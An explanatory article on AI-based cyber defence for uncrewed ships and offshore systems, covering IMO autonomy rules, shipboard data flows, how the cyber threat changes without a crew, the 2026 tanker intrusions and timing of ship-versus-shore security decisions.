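# AI-Based Cyber Defence for Uncrewed Ships and Offshore Systems

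## Uncrewed ships and offshore systems and how they are run

Uncrewed ships and offshore systems are vessels, underwater vehicles and fixed installations that work at sea with no one on board. People on shore run some of them over satellite and radio links, onboard software runs others, and most use both. All of them rely on computers and data links for work that a crew once did by eye and hand. An attacker who gets into those computers or feeds them false signals can change where a vessel goes or what its machinery does. AI-based defence is software that uses learned models or automated planning to detect, judge or respond to such an attack.

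### Kinds of system

Most autonomous cargo and passenger ships now in service still carry crew. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that sets safety rules for shipping, defines a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) as one that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. A ship with a full crew can fit that definition, as the Japanese ferry Olympia Dream Seto does. It detects other ships, steers around them and docks by itself, but a crew stays aboard to monitor the trip and respond in emergencies, according to The Japan News article *Autonomous Passenger Ship Connects Mainland with Remote Island in Seto Inland Sea* (2026). It is one of four Japanese ships that had approval for autonomous commercial operation by March 2026, according to the Nippon.com article *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation*. In Norway, the electric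 cargo vessel Marit was built to cross the Oslofjord with no one aboard but carries two people while it waits for final approval, according to the research organisation SINTEF in *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*.

Smaller surface craft have gone further. Reach Remote 1, an uncrewed 24-metre vessel, surveys the seabed and inspects offshore gas installations. In October 2025 its owner, Reach Subsea, announced that it had a Norwegian permit to operate the vessel without a support ship alongside (*Reach Remote 1*, 2025). In May 2026 the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency reported that it had accepted the Norwegian certification for work in UK waters (*UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations*, 2026). A sister vessel has since completed a 26-day remote operation off Australia, according to the builder, Kongsberg Maritime.

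Navies have bought more of these craft. The US Navy went from four small uncrewed surface vessels to hundreds during 2025, according to *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year* (Fletcher, 2026). It also has a few larger ones, including the 42-metre Seahawk, which left San Diego with an aircraft carrier group in late September 2026 (*Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first*, The Straits Times, 2026).

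There are two main types of underwater vehicle. A remotely operated vehicle is attached to a cable and steered by a pilot, who now sometimes works on land. The contractor DeepOcean ran one in the Norwegian Sea from a centre in Haugesund, according to Marine Technology News' *DeepOcean Carries Out First Onshore-Managed Subsea Intervention*. An autonomous underwater vehicle has no cable and follows a stored mission. Most are small, but the US Navy's Orca is 85 feet long and can leave from a pier without a mother ship, according to ExecutiveGov's *Top 5 UUV and USV Use Cases at the Navy* (2026).

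Uncrewed offshore systems also include wind farms and unattended platforms, which stay in one place. Technicians visit a turbine or small gas platform for maintenance, and operators run it remotely between visits.

The number of craft that operate with nobody aboard is hard to establish. *Autonomy Offshore* (Reiner, 2026) cites a market count of 825 designs and prototypes from more than 300 suppliers, but this count covers products on offer and includes types that carry crews. When IMO announced its new rules in *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), it said only that the number of crewless or remotely operated ships was "currently limited". Law explains part of the gap between small and large craft in uncrewed operation. Small craft usually stay in one country's waters under that country's rules, as Reiner points out, whereas a large ship in international trade needs acceptance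 from every state on its route. US statutes prescribe minimum crews, and the Coast Guard has little authority to waive them, according to *The Challenges and Rewards of Pushing Ahead with Autonomous Ships* (MarineLink, 2026). Expectations have also come down. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president of the ship-certifying body ABS, describes a shift of focus from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones.

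### Four degrees, or one function at a time

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) sorts ships into four degrees of autonomy. iTrust (2023), a cyber security research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, quotes them in its guidelines for protecting autonomous ships.

| Degree | Who is on board | Who or what controls the ship |
|---|---|---|
| One | Seafarers, ready to take control | The seafarers, with some automated processes and decision support |
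| Two | Seafarers, available to take over | Operators at another location |
| Three | No seafarers | Operators at another location |
| Four | Not specified | The ship's own operating system |

The four degrees of autonomy combine two separate questions, whether anyone is aboard and whether a person or a program makes the decisions. A ferry that docks itself while the captain watches is highly automated and fully crewed, and none of the degrees describes it well. People also use the terms loosely. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency called Reach Remote 1 "fully autonomous", while Reach Subsea said its permit was for operating the vessel entirely remotely.

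IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, adopted in May 2026 and not yet mandatory, treats each ship function separately. A function is autonomous if its equipment can, under specified conditions, determine control actions without human intervention, and remotely operated if someone operates it from outside the ship. For each function, the owner should state which of the two applies, which "agent" (a human or software) performs it, who supervises, and where that agent is. Navigation has four parts: planning the voyage, keeping track of the surroundings, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route. Any of them can be autonomous or remotely operated, and this can change between stretches of the voyage.

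Norwegian practice shows why this description is more useful to a defender. According to SINTEF, three ships there now sail without a chief engineer on board, and one chief engineer oversees all three from land. The navigator is to move ashore next, and then the captain. An attacker who takes over the link to shore can already interfere with the supervision of the machinery, but a navigator is still on the bridge. Anyone judging the security of such a ship should first ask for the list of functions.

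The Code defines several other terms that are common in discussions of these ships' safety. The *operational envelope* sets out the capabilities and limits of the ship as a whole, including its area of operation, the weather, the traffic and the coverage of its data links. Each system on board has its own *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which it works as intended. If fog obscures the cameras' view, the camera system is outside its domain, but a ship that can still navigate safely by radar remains inside its envelope. IMO calls this a *degraded state*. A ship that cannot stay within its envelope should enter a *fallback state*, a condition its designers defined in advance, such as lying at anchor. A ship that is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state is in an *unsafe state*. To *override* a function means to take control of it from the software or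 the remote operator.

This scheme depends on detecting when a limit has been crossed. In 2023, iTrust regarded it as a critical weakness of degree-three ships that their systems could not assess their own competence and hand back control, so operators had to watch for trouble. Under the MASS Code, each autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is still inside its domain. This is harder during a cyberattack than in fog, because a system that checks itself against falsified data may find nothing wrong.

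### One voyage, from sensor to shore

iTrust divides an uncrewed ship into an autonomous navigation system, a controller for machinery and other ship functions, a communication system and a centre on shore, though it notes that researchers disagree on exactly which systems to include. Makers use different names for these systems, but the data follow much the same path from one maker's ships to another's.

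Every MASS must have a human master, who may be on land if nobody is aboard. The master approves the voyage plan before departure, and under the Code the navigation system should not be able to use or change a plan without the master's approval.

Once the vessel is under way, it relies on sensors to monitor its surroundings. Radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detect other vessels directly. One receiver works out the vessel's position from GPS or similar satellite signals, and another picks up the automatic identification system (AIS), the radio messages in which ships broadcast who and where they are. Both receivers depend on signals transmitted by others, which an attacker can try to imitate. In May 2026 IMO adopted a resolution to introduce an alternative to AIS that includes authentication, but it does not expect the new rules to enter into force until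 January 2028.

The autonomous navigation system, which can navigate the ship without human intervention under stated conditions, merges these inputs into a list of nearby vessels with their courses and speeds. For each vessel, it calculates how close the two ships will pass and when. If **r** is the other vessel's position relative to the ship and **v** its relative velocity, the time to the closest point is *t* = −(**r**·**v**)/|**v**|², and the distance at that moment is |**r** + **v***t*|. Two ships approaching head-on from six nautical miles apart, at 10 knots each, would meet in 18 minutes. Radar measures **r** directly, but for a vessel known only from AIS, the system has to subtract the ship's own satellite position from the position in the message, so an error in either position becomes an error in **r**. When the predicted distance falls below a set limit, the navigation system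 selects a new course or speed that complies with the collision regulations.

That command goes to the machinery control computers, which move the rudder or thrusters, set the engine power and return data on how the equipment is running.

The vessel exchanges steering commands, alarms and other data with land, by satellite far from shore and over 4G or 5G near the coast. Reach Subsea, for example, also streams live video, sensor data and operational logs to a platform that its clients can view, according to Kongsberg Maritime. Every viewer's account then needs protection too.

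A remote operations centre lets people operate some or all of a ship's functions from elsewhere. Kongsberg Maritime assigned the pilot operations of Reach Remote 1 to a centre in Horten, Norway, run by Massterly, its joint venture with the shipping group Wilhelmsen. The economics of such centres depend on one team watching several vessels. In the set-up that SINTEF helped to develop, the screens show only the most critical information until a ship needs help. If several ships run into difficulty together, a second team takes over some of them. Ramidi (2026), in *The MASS Code*, warns that a ratio of operators to ships that looks efficient on a normal day may be unsafe when several ships are in trouble at once. Bad weather can cause this, as can an attacker who finds a flaw shared by a whole fleet.

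Equipment makers can also connect to the vessel. iTrust lists remote troubleshooting among the uses of the satellite link, and this often means that the maker of an engine or navigation system logs in to find a fault. With no engineer aboard, this may be the only way to find the fault before the vessel returns to port. The ship's security then also depends on the maker's laptops and passwords, which belong to neither the ship nor the remote operations centre.

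### Operational technology and why it is hard to update

The machinery control computers on this voyage are operational technology, meaning the computers and networks that control physical equipment such as engines, rudders and valves. iTrust distinguishes operational technology from ordinary information technology, such as office systems, because an attack on it can threaten life or the safe running of the ship, which is not usually true of an attack on office systems.

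Shipboard control systems are harder to keep up to date than office computers. An office can restart its computers overnight to install a security fix, but a ship at sea cannot stop its engine controller whenever one comes out. Equipment stays in service for decades, and owners add new systems to old ones. For example, the Japanese cargo ship Hokuren Maru No. 2 dates from 2016 and received its sensors for autonomous navigation later, as The Maritime Executive reported in *Japan Certifies Its First RoRo with Autonomous Navigation* (2026).

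The need for approval slows software updates further. Under the MASS Code, an update that may affect the compatibility, security or stability of any software system can count as a major modification, which calls for an additional survey. When the software changes, owners should also re-evaluate the ship's concept of operations, the document on which its approval is based. IMO has good reason to ask for this, since a faulty update can disable a rudder just as an attacker can, and nobody is aboard to restart the controller by hand. As a result, known flaws will sometimes remain unpatched until the next port call or longer, and the other defences have to allow for that.

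### What "remote" and "hostile" mean in practice

The designers of the Reach Remote vessels chose proven technology because they expected the vessels to spend up to 30 days alone in the North Sea, according to Kongsberg Maritime's *REACH REMOTE*. A ship making 12 knots needs more than 13 hours to bring a technician to a vessel 300 kilometres from port, and reaching one on an ocean passage can take days. The US Navy's Sea Hunter sailed more than 2,000 nautical miles autonomously from Pearl Harbor to San Diego in 2026, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities* (2026). A 12-knot ship leaving from either port would have needed more than three days to reach it at the midpoint.

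Remote ships and offshore systems also lose their communication links for reasons unrelated to an attack. According to Kongsberg Maritime, seagulls nested on the satellite antennas of Reach Remote 1 and interrupted its connection. A defence that treats every lost link as an attack would have stopped the vessel unnecessarily.

In hostile waters, signals may be interrupted deliberately by jamming or spoofing. Jamming drowns out a signal with a stronger one on the same frequencies, and spoofing replaces it with a false one. A jammed receiver usually shows that something is wrong, but a spoofed one can keep reporting a plausible position. Naval designers plan for losing both communication links and positioning. Seahawk can switch to other communication paths if its main link fails, and in tests it reached its waypoints without GPS, according to ExecutiveBiz.

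Pirates, criminals or hostile states could also board a vessel to tamper with its systems or steal them, as iTrust notes. Anyone who seized an uncrewed vessel would have its computers too. Uncrewed craft are now used in combat. Military Times reported in *CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems* (2026) that three uncrewed US Navy craft struck a naval maintenance site at Bandar Abbas, Iran, in July 2026. Merchant ships use the same waters, and in May 2026 IMO member states adopted a resolution to support the evacuation of ships and seafarers trapped in the Persian Gulf.

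### The three jobs of an AI-based defence

Under the MASS Code, a ship should have means to detect cyber intrusion or interference, but IMO leaves the choice of technology open. AI can help with detection and two other tasks.

One job is to detect attacks in the data that pass between the ship's computers. Many detectors use *anomaly detection*, which means they learn a model of normal behaviour and flag whatever departs from it. This can reveal previously unseen attacks, but it also flags much harmless activity. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless observations that a detector flags as attacks. At a rate of one in a thousand, a detector that checks one observation a second would raise about 86 false alarms a day, or nearly 2,600 on a 30-day mission.

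Another job is to check the data a ship receives about its position and surroundings, which can be false even if no one has broken into its computers. Software can compare the satellite position with the coastline on the radar, or a vessel announced over AIS with what the cameras show. The recognition software also needs protection from *adversarial attacks*, which are inputs made to cause errors in a machine-learning model. One example would be a painted pattern that makes a camera system miss a boat.

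The remaining job is to respond by blocking a connection, isolating part of the network, switching to a back-up or putting the ship into a fallback state. Fixed rules can do some of this. A *cyber defence agent* is software that chooses and carries out such actions by itself. Developers often train one by *reinforcement learning*, which is trial and error with rewards for good outcomes. Mistakes are more serious here than in detection. A false alarm takes up an operator's time, but an agent that wrongly isolates the steering controls can leave the ship unable to steer in a shipping lane.

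## How the cyber threat changes when no one is on board

The best-documented cyberattacks on ships at sea have hit ships with crews. To judge the threat to an uncrewed ship, a defender has to work out how those crews helped or harmed security, then exclude those effects. Much of the evidence comes from attacks on tankers in 2026. NPR's *The U.S. government is investigating Iranian ties to as many as 50* (2026) reports that US officials have intelligence suggesting that hackers compromised up to 50 commercial vessels. But a Trump administration official counted only four incidents, with limited disruption, according to a Greek news report, Proto Thema's *Στόχος κυβερνοεπίθεσεων τουλάχιστον 50 τάνκερ που μετέφεραν ενεργειακά, λένε οι ΗΠΑ*.

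### What a crew does for security

Crews sometimes notice that something is wrong. NPR reported that people on several of the tankers became suspicious when email failed or they could not log in to their accounts, and on at least one tanker because communications stayed down for a long time. Other crews did not know they had been attacked, according to Proto Thema. People are therefore poor at detecting a quiet intrusion, and software that inspects all network traffic may well do better. But an uncrewed ship has no one using email or logging in every morning, so those early signs are lost. It also loses a source of information outside the network, because an engineer can hear the engine speed up or smell hot oil even when the screen shows normal readings.

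On a crewed ship, an officer who doubts the chart display can look out of the window, a check that does not depend on the ship's computers. False satellite positions have helped to put ships aground, including the MSC Antonia in 2025, according to The Maritime Executive's *The VL Prosperity Breach*. On an uncrewed ship, software and operators on land must check the display against data that pass through the ship's computers, and an intruder who controls those computers can freeze or alter the data.

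Manual control is probably the biggest loss. Svante Einarsson of the ship advisory firm DNV told Bloomberg that most vessels have other systems that let the crew keep operating after an attack (*Hackers Breached Propulsion System of US-Bound Oil Tanker*, gCaptain, 2026). On a typical large ship, the crew can run the engine from a panel beside it and steer from the compartment that houses the steering gear. Proto Thema reports that experts cite manual control as a reason the most extreme scenarios are hard to bring about. Designers can give an uncrewed ship a second controller with its own wiring, but an attacker may be able to reach that controller too if it accepts commands from shore.

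A crew can also respond to an attack by unplugging equipment. If they pull the cable from the satellite terminal, the ship loses email and reports to the office, which it can do without for a day or two. On an uncrewed ship, the same cable carries the remote operator's commands, so unplugging it shuts out the operator as well as the attacker. A relay or a program can break the connection, but someone has to decide in advance when it should. An attacker who learns the rule can trigger it on purpose to cut the ship off.

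Crews protect themselves against boarders by keeping a lookout, raising the alarm and locking themselves in. Cameras, locks and hatch sensors can replace the lookout, but they cannot bring help any faster, and a boarder may have hours alone with the equipment. Uncrewed ships do have some advantages, since there is no one for pirates to take hostage and a ship built without a bridge has no wheel for them to use.

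The last job is repair, which includes restarting computers, restoring files from back-ups and swapping broken parts. Crews can't fix everything. In September 2026, the crew of a tanker carrying liquefied natural gas (LNG) from the United States to Europe reported a systems failure as a suspected cyberattack, according to gCaptain's *Another Tanker Suffers Failure as Crew Suspect Cyber Attack* (2026). The Italian coast guard described it only as a malfunction in the cargo-monitoring systems. The ship had a full crew but still needed a company technician, and nobody could establish the cause, according to Mondaq's *Recent Cyber Incidents Underscore The Need For Maritime Cybersecurity Compliance*. On an uncrewed ship, operators can reinstall software over the link or switch to a spare computer. If the link is broken or the attacker has ruined the hardware, the ship has to wait for someone to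 come aboard.

### Infections that crews bring aboard

Crews help to solve cyber problems, but they also cause many of them. CyberOwl, a company that monitors ships' networks, traced more than half of the attempted intrusions it detected to storage devices such as USB sticks, according to The Straits Times' *US tracking cyberthreats against nearly 20 ships worldwide*. Most of the others came from internet downloads or from phishing messages, which trick people into giving away a password or opening a harmful file.

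On crewed ships, much of the exposure to malware comes from ordinary work. After malware hit a ship bound for New York in February 2019, investigators led by the US Coast Guard learned that people commonly handed over cargo data at the pier on USB drives. Crews then plugged the drives into the ship's computers without scanning them, according to WorkBoat's *Coast Guard issues cybersecurity safety alert* (2019). According to MarineLink, crew members can also download chart updates on an office computer and carry them to the bridge on a USB stick, bypassing every firewall, and the chart computer may still run Windows XP or Windows 7. Criminals have also bribed seafarers to plug in an infected drive.

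Russell Kempley, CyberOwl's chief executive, estimates that over 60% of the malware the company detects gives an outsider remote access, according to Holt's *When the Hacker Comes Aboard*. The first intruder often sells this access to another. On one container ship, CyberOwl found such malware on the business computers. Someone had wrongly connected a cargo system, which calculates how to distribute the weight on board, to the same network. Kempley saw no sign that the attacker was targeting the cargo system, and the malware would still have had to get past several barriers to cause physical harm. An uncrewed ship would have few or no business computers, so this mistake would be less likely.

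CyberOwl's figures don't show that removing the crew would remove more than half the danger, because they count only the attempts it detected, and some kinds are easier to detect than others. Security software can recognise a known virus on a USB stick, but an intruder who logs in with a stolen password looks like a legitimate user. People also still visit uncrewed ships. Technicians bring laptops and surveyors bring drives, and there is no crew to watch what they plug in.

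When staff move ashore, phishing attacks target them there. In March 2026, U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command's *Awareness for Increased Phishing* (2026) warned that campaigns against ports and shipping had become more common and more sophisticated. A deceived operator may expose every ship that the centre controls, rather than the single ship a deceived seafarer exposes.

### Routes that stay open and routes that open up

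Attackers entered many of the tankers without needing help from anyone on board. According to NPR, they exploited known flaws in FortiGate devices, Fortinet firewalls that control traffic between the internet and the ship's network. From there, the attackers moved from the office computers into the operational technology. On 4 September 2026, the U.S. Coast Guard and FBI's *Fortinet FortiGate Vulnerabilities* (2026) warned that hackers working for states were exploiting these devices on ships and in ports, and cited an estimate that log-in details for 74,000 of them had leaked. The security firm Cydome counted more than 86,000 leaked administrator log-ins. They included 703 internet addresses linked to maritime satellite providers, according to Riviera.

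A ship may have little protection behind its firewall. In CBS News' *Coast Guard and FBI boarded 2 energy tankers due to cyberattacks*, Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security firm Dragos, describes ships on which navigation, propulsion, ballast and steering all share one network. An uncrewed ship can have the same weakness, and it has more reason to stay connected.

The remote operations centre gives attackers a new route to the ship. An intruder there can send commands that the ship will carry out, whereas an intruder in an ordinary shipping office can steal documents and upset schedules. Officials have disagreed about how much an attacker could do. Asked about "remote hijacking", Rear Admiral Amy Grable, the head of Coast Guard Cyber Command, told CBS News that it was a good way to characterise the risk. Quinton DuBose, a former Coast Guard cyber official, thought an attacker would more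 likely disable one or two important systems, because ships are very complicated. That argument is weaker for an uncrewed ship, because its builders have already linked the engine, rudder and navigation so that someone can run them all from one place. iTrust likens the ship's central controller to a virtual captain, and an intruder who takes it over needs to know much less about the machinery.

Sharing software across a fleet affects how break-ins cluster more than it affects their average number. Suppose each of ten ships has a 5% chance of being broken into in a given year. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of three or more in the same year is about 1%. If all ten ships have the same flaw and one attack works on all of them, there is a 5% chance of ten break-ins at once. The average is half a break-in per year in both cases. Crewed fleets also share software, but each ship has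 its own crew to look after it.

Attackers can also get in through equipment makers' remote connections. *Maritime Cyberattacks Doubled in 2025* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that the Korean security firm Cytur warns about remote connections to engine and ballast controls. The makers are also targets themselves. In October 2025, criminals encrypted the data of Furuno, a Japanese company that builds radars and electronic chart systems, and disabled its back-up servers, temporarily interrupting service, updates and parts deliveries. A ship with officers aboard can usually manage while its radar maker recovers, but an uncrewed ship with a faulty radar may have to stop.

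Finally, small unattended craft are the easiest to carry off, and the computers on any captured vessel may hold the passwords or digital keys that identify it to the remote operations centre. If the owner has used the same keys throughout the fleet, whoever took it can impersonate the other vessels as well.

### The tanker boardings of August 2026

A Coast Guard and FBI team boarded the VL Prosperity, a 333-metre Liberian-flagged oil tanker, on 21 August 2026 and stayed for four days. The ship was carrying nearly two million barrels of Saudi crude from Egypt to Galveston, Texas. On 24 August the agencies boarded the Kohaku, a gas carrier built in 2023 that was heading to Texas to load, according to PortNews' *US probes tanker cyberattacks as threat watch widens to nearly 20 ships*.

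US officials have confirmed little on the record. The agencies had indications that someone had compromised the networks of both ships. *Coast Guard, FBI boarded tanker after attack by ‘foreign cyber actors’* (Greig, 2026) reports that the Coast Guard blamed "foreign cyber actors" for the first case without identifying them. Grable told CBS News that investigators found malicious activity but no evidence that the ship had become unsafe to navigate. The agencies knew of no disruption to operations or danger to the crews. The VL Prosperity's manager later said that the Coast Guard had cleared the ship to resume normal operations.

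Unnamed officials told Bloomberg that hackers had gained temporary access to the VL Prosperity's propulsion system, according to gCaptain. The officials did not know how long the access lasted or what the hackers could have controlled with it. Bloomberg also reported that the ship had lost communications before the boarding.

The most dramatic details come only from Iranian state media. On 20 August the Mehr news agency, citing an unnamed crew member, reported that attackers had struck on 7 August in the Strait of Gibraltar and cut communications for 30 hours. They had supposedly also reduced the flow of cooling water to the engine, increased the engine's speed and interfered with the fuel system. Iranian media also claimed that the hackers had reached the navigation and cargo systems. Lee found the technical details very realistic, but this shows only that the source understood ships' engines.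 DuBose noted that hackers linked to Iran often exaggerate. The American side has given some support to the claim that the attackers had access to the propulsion system, but none to the claim that they tampered with the engine.

Nobody has established who was responsible. The VL Prosperity's captain received a message about a "planned execution" over the delivery of Saudi oil, but its senders may not have been involved in the hacking, according to TechRadar's *Cyberattacks against tankers are on the rise*. Iran is a leading suspect, and investigators have not ruled out Russia.

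Even less is publicly known about the Kohaku. The Coast Guard's early statement mentioned only the 21 August boarding, while the FBI spoke of two ships. MarineLink's *U.S. Bound Tankers Hacked, says USCG* (2026) pointed out that neither agency explained the difference. A person familiar with the case told The Wall Street Journal that both tankers had received bomb threats.

It is also unclear who first raised the alarm. The agencies said the crews had reported the incidents, according to The Maritime Executive's *USCG and FBI Investigate Cyberattacks on US-Bound Tankers*, while Grable said other government agencies had alerted the Coast Guard. Both accounts may be true. If the crews were the first to report the problem, an uncrewed ship would have had to detect it itself.

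### The same attacks with no one aboard

If the VL Prosperity had been run from a remote operations centre, with the same network and the same intruders, the break-in might have been no harder. If the attackers came through the firewall, as they did on other ships, the absence of a crew would not have affected how they got in.

When communications failed, the real crew could see at once that the ship was still afloat and on course. Operators ashore would have seen their screens go blank, and could not immediately have known whether the cause was an intruder, a jammer or a broken antenna. An uncrewed tanker would have had to navigate by itself or stay in its fallback state for 30 hours, long enough to cover 360 nautical miles at 12 knots. The Strait of Gibraltar is a bad place to enter a fallback state, because it is full of traffic and mostly too deep for anchoring.

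If Mehr's account is right, an engineer could have read the gauges on the engine and taken control there. An uncrewed ship would have had to rely on protective devices that stop an engine when it runs too fast or too hot, and these would have helped only if the attackers could not reach them too. Even then, stopping the engine would have protected it but left a loaded supertanker adrift. The American account describes only an intrusion. If the attackers changed nothing, an uncrewed ship could have sailed on to Texas as the real one did, and nobody would have known about the intrusion unless monitoring software or a government agency had spotted it.

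Boarding an uncrewed ship would have been harder. The agencies called the captain, crew and company staff "critical partners" in dealing with the threat, according to NPR. Without a crew, investigators would have needed passwords, network plans and a guide from the company before they could start. If the ship had no cabins, they would also have had nowhere to sleep for four days. The authorities might well have kept the ship offshore until the owner could show that it was safe. But the threat to the captain would have had much less force if the captain had been in an office on land.

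Without a crew, the Kohaku would probably have run into trouble at the terminal. To load liquefied gas, the ship and the terminal have to coordinate their valves, pumps and tank gauges. Terminal staff can ask a crew to check a valve or read a gauge. With no one aboard, they would have had to rely on data from a network that investigators suspected hackers had compromised, or send people aboard first. Too little is known about the intrusion to say whether the ship would have been in more danger at sea.

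### Lab Dookhtegan and the satellite provider

A cyberattack on Iranian oil tankers would have done far more damage if the ships had been uncrewed. In March 2025, the group Lab Dookhtegan claimed responsibility for disrupting the tankers' communications. Cydome put the number of ships affected at more than 100, according to The Straits Times, while The Maritime Executive reported dozens.

The group penetrated Fanava, the Iranian company that provided the ships' satellite connections, so it did not have to break into each ship separately. From there it took control of the internet telephone service for the whole fleet. It copied and published documents belonging to two state shipping companies. Finally, it overwrote the memory of the ships' modems so thoroughly that someone had to replace each modem by hand.

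If a cyberattack disabled the satellite modems on a fleet of crewed tankers, the crews would lose contact with their office and find it harder to deal with ports. Their officers could still navigate, talk to nearby ships by radio and have new modems fitted in port. If the tankers were uncrewed, they would all lose contact with their remote masters and engineers at once, and could no longer receive software repairs over that link. Each ship would have to finish its voyage alone or enter a fallback state and wait.

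If ten teams of technicians had shared 100 ships, and each ship had taken two days to reach and repair, the last ships would have waited 20 days. A second connection would have prevented most of this wait, but only if it came from another provider and used a different kind of modem. Assessments of an uncrewed ship's back-up link should check whether a single company could disable both connections, by mistake or under attack.

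### What AI has changed for attackers

AI helps attackers most where they used to need time or specialist knowledge. They have to find a poorly protected ship, get past its firewall and work out how its machinery is connected. Lee told CBS News that AI can pick out weak systems and speed up attempts to breach them, and that it is particularly good at getting past the single firewall many ships rely on. Working out how the machinery is connected still takes some knowledge of the ship. A language model can supply part of that knowledge by explaining a controller's manual or an unfamiliar protocol. It can also write a convincing phishing message in the language of whoever is on duty.

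Officials have begun to warn about AI's effect on the cyber threat to ships. In September 2026 Grable said that "artificial intelligence is accelerating the rate at which we need to take action". Grable added that an attacker would not need to be very sophisticated to get from a ship's network to its machinery, because malicious code is already available. In February, Cytur had predicted that 2026 would bring the first hacking campaigns run largely or entirely by AI, which would let less skilled people attack ships. Cytur sells security services, so its forecast deserves some caution.

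The tanker cases do not settle the matter. A US official told NPR that the attacks were unsophisticated and used a known flaw that basic precautions would have dealt with. Statistics also differ on how quickly attacks are increasing. Cytur found that maritime cyberattacks doubled in 2025, whereas Coast Guard Cyber Command, which counts only incidents that companies report to it, recorded 42 in the US maritime sector, up from 36, according to Holt. Operational technology was involved in 62% of the Coast Guard's cyber missions in 2025, up from 46% the year before, which is a clearer sign of trouble for uncrewed ships.

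Faster attacks are a particular problem for a ship that cannot install updates at sea. Suppose the ship reaches port and installs a security fix 30 days after the maker publishes it. If attackers need 20 days to work out how to exploit the flaw, the ship is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts their work to two days, it is exposed for 28. A crew might at least disconnect the vulnerable device in the meantime. On an uncrewed ship, that device may be the firewall on the only link to shore, so disconnecting it would cut the ship off from its operators.

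AI also makes it easier to repeat an attack. Older ships vary widely, which protects them a little because an attacker has to study each one. In a fleet of identical uncrewed ships, an attacker can use what they learn from one ship against many others.

### Threats with and without a crew

The table compares an uncrewed ship with a crewed one that has similar equipment and sails the same route. The ratings cover how likely an attack is and how much harm it could do. They are judgements, because the incidents they are based on all involved crewed ships.

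| Threat | Without a crew | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Infected storage devices | Lower | Nobody carries files around the ship between visits, though technicians still bring laptops and drives. |
| Phishing and downloads on board | Lower | Nobody reads email or browses the internet there. |
| Phishing of staff ashore | Higher | A stolen account may give control of one or more ships. |
| Bribed or careless insiders | Unchanged | Fewer people have access on board, but those ashore can do more damage. |
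| Break-in through the ship's firewall | Higher | It is about as likely, but nobody aboard can notice its effects or safely unplug the link. |
| Loss of the satellite link | Higher | The ship loses its operators as well as its communications. |
| Attack through an equipment maker | Higher | The ship depends more on remote repairs and updates. |
| Flaw shared by a whole fleet | Higher | Many ships may need help at once, and none has a crew to provide it. |
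| False positions or sensor data | Higher | Nobody can check them by looking outside. |
| Tampering with engine or steering | Higher | Nobody can take over at the machinery. |
| Boarding and capture | Higher | Boarders have time alone with the computers, although they find no hostages. |
| Threats against seafarers | Lower | Staff ashore are harder to reach and are not on the ship. |
| Theft of business data | Unchanged | Criminals can still steal and sell cargo lists and ship designs from company offices. |

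## Dividing security decisions between the ship and the shore

When an uncrewed ship comes under attack, either people ashore decide what to do or software on board does. People are better at making sense of an unusual situation, but their help takes time to arrive. They can be left to decide only if

*D* + *S* + *U* + *C* < *H*

*D* is the time to detect the attack, *S* the time to send the alert, and *U* the time an operator needs to understand it and choose a response. *C* is the time for the command to take effect, including the time the ship takes to turn or stop. *H* is the time until harm. Both *D* and *H* start when the attack begins to affect the ship. If the left side is larger, a system on board has to act without a person.

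The safety engineering paper *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer* (Fjortoft and Rodseth, 2020) states that the link between people and automation must leave a person enough time to understand the situation and respond correctly. This is harder to guarantee in an attack than in a breakdown, because an attacker can choose the worst moment and may also be able to block the alert.

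### A ship pushed towards a shoal

The figures in this example are invented. An attacker sends a ship false satellite positions that drift slowly to one side. The navigation system steers the other way to correct an error that does not exist. This moves the ship sideways at 1 m/s towards a shoal 500 m away, so it will run aground in 500 seconds.

| Step | Time taken | Time since the push began |
|---|---|---|
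| Software on board detects the false position | 60 s | 60 s |
| The alert reaches the remote operations centre | 2 s | 62 s |
| An operator understands it and chooses a response | 180 s | 242 s |
| The operator's command reaches the ship's controls | 30 s | 272 s |
| The ship turns away | 90 s | 362 s |

The shore succeeds with 138 seconds to spare. If the satellite link fails for 30 minutes as the push begins, the alert arrives about 22 minutes after the ship has grounded. Any outage longer than 138 seconds uses up the margin. A defender should not assume that the false position and the lost link are independent, because an attacker who can cause one may be able to cause both.

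Software that detected the false position and turned the ship by itself would need about 150 seconds, with or without a link. If the shoal were only 100 m away, even that would be too slow. The ship would then need faster detection, a navigation system that did not follow the false signal, or a route further from the shoal.

*H* changes along the route. In mid-ocean the same push might do no harm for hours, and the decision could safely go to the shore. The defender therefore has to repeat the calculation for each stretch of the voyage, using slow rather than average values for each step. One way to record the result is to write a minimum time to harm into the ship's operational envelope. This would also suit a ship that changes routes. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, point out that when approval is tied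 to one area, moving the ship can mean a costly new approval.

### How long links stay down

The best public evidence on outages comes from US Navy trials. In August 2025, a worldwide failure of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, left two dozen uncrewed boats drifting off California and stopped operations for almost an hour, according to Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026). The interruption lasted about 25 times as long as the margin in the example and affected every boat at once.

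Starlink had already struggled to keep a solid connection in April 2025, because tests with several uncrewed boats and flying drones needed so much data. In a safety report, the Navy also blamed radios from one supplier and a network system from another. Connections were intermittent during more tests in the weeks before the August failure, and the cause was not immediately clear. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a research group in Washington, told Reuters that the service is still worth having because it is available everywhere. That is reasonable for a buyer, provided the boats can operate safely for an hour without a connection.

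These reports don't show how often a merchant ship loses its link, since they cover a few trials that went wrong. An owner can get a better figure from the ship's own records. The useful number is the share of outages that last longer than the margin, which average availability doesn't show. A link that works 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. Those nine hours would hardly matter to the ship in the example if they were spread over thousands of five-second gaps, but a single nine-hour outage near a coast could wreck it.

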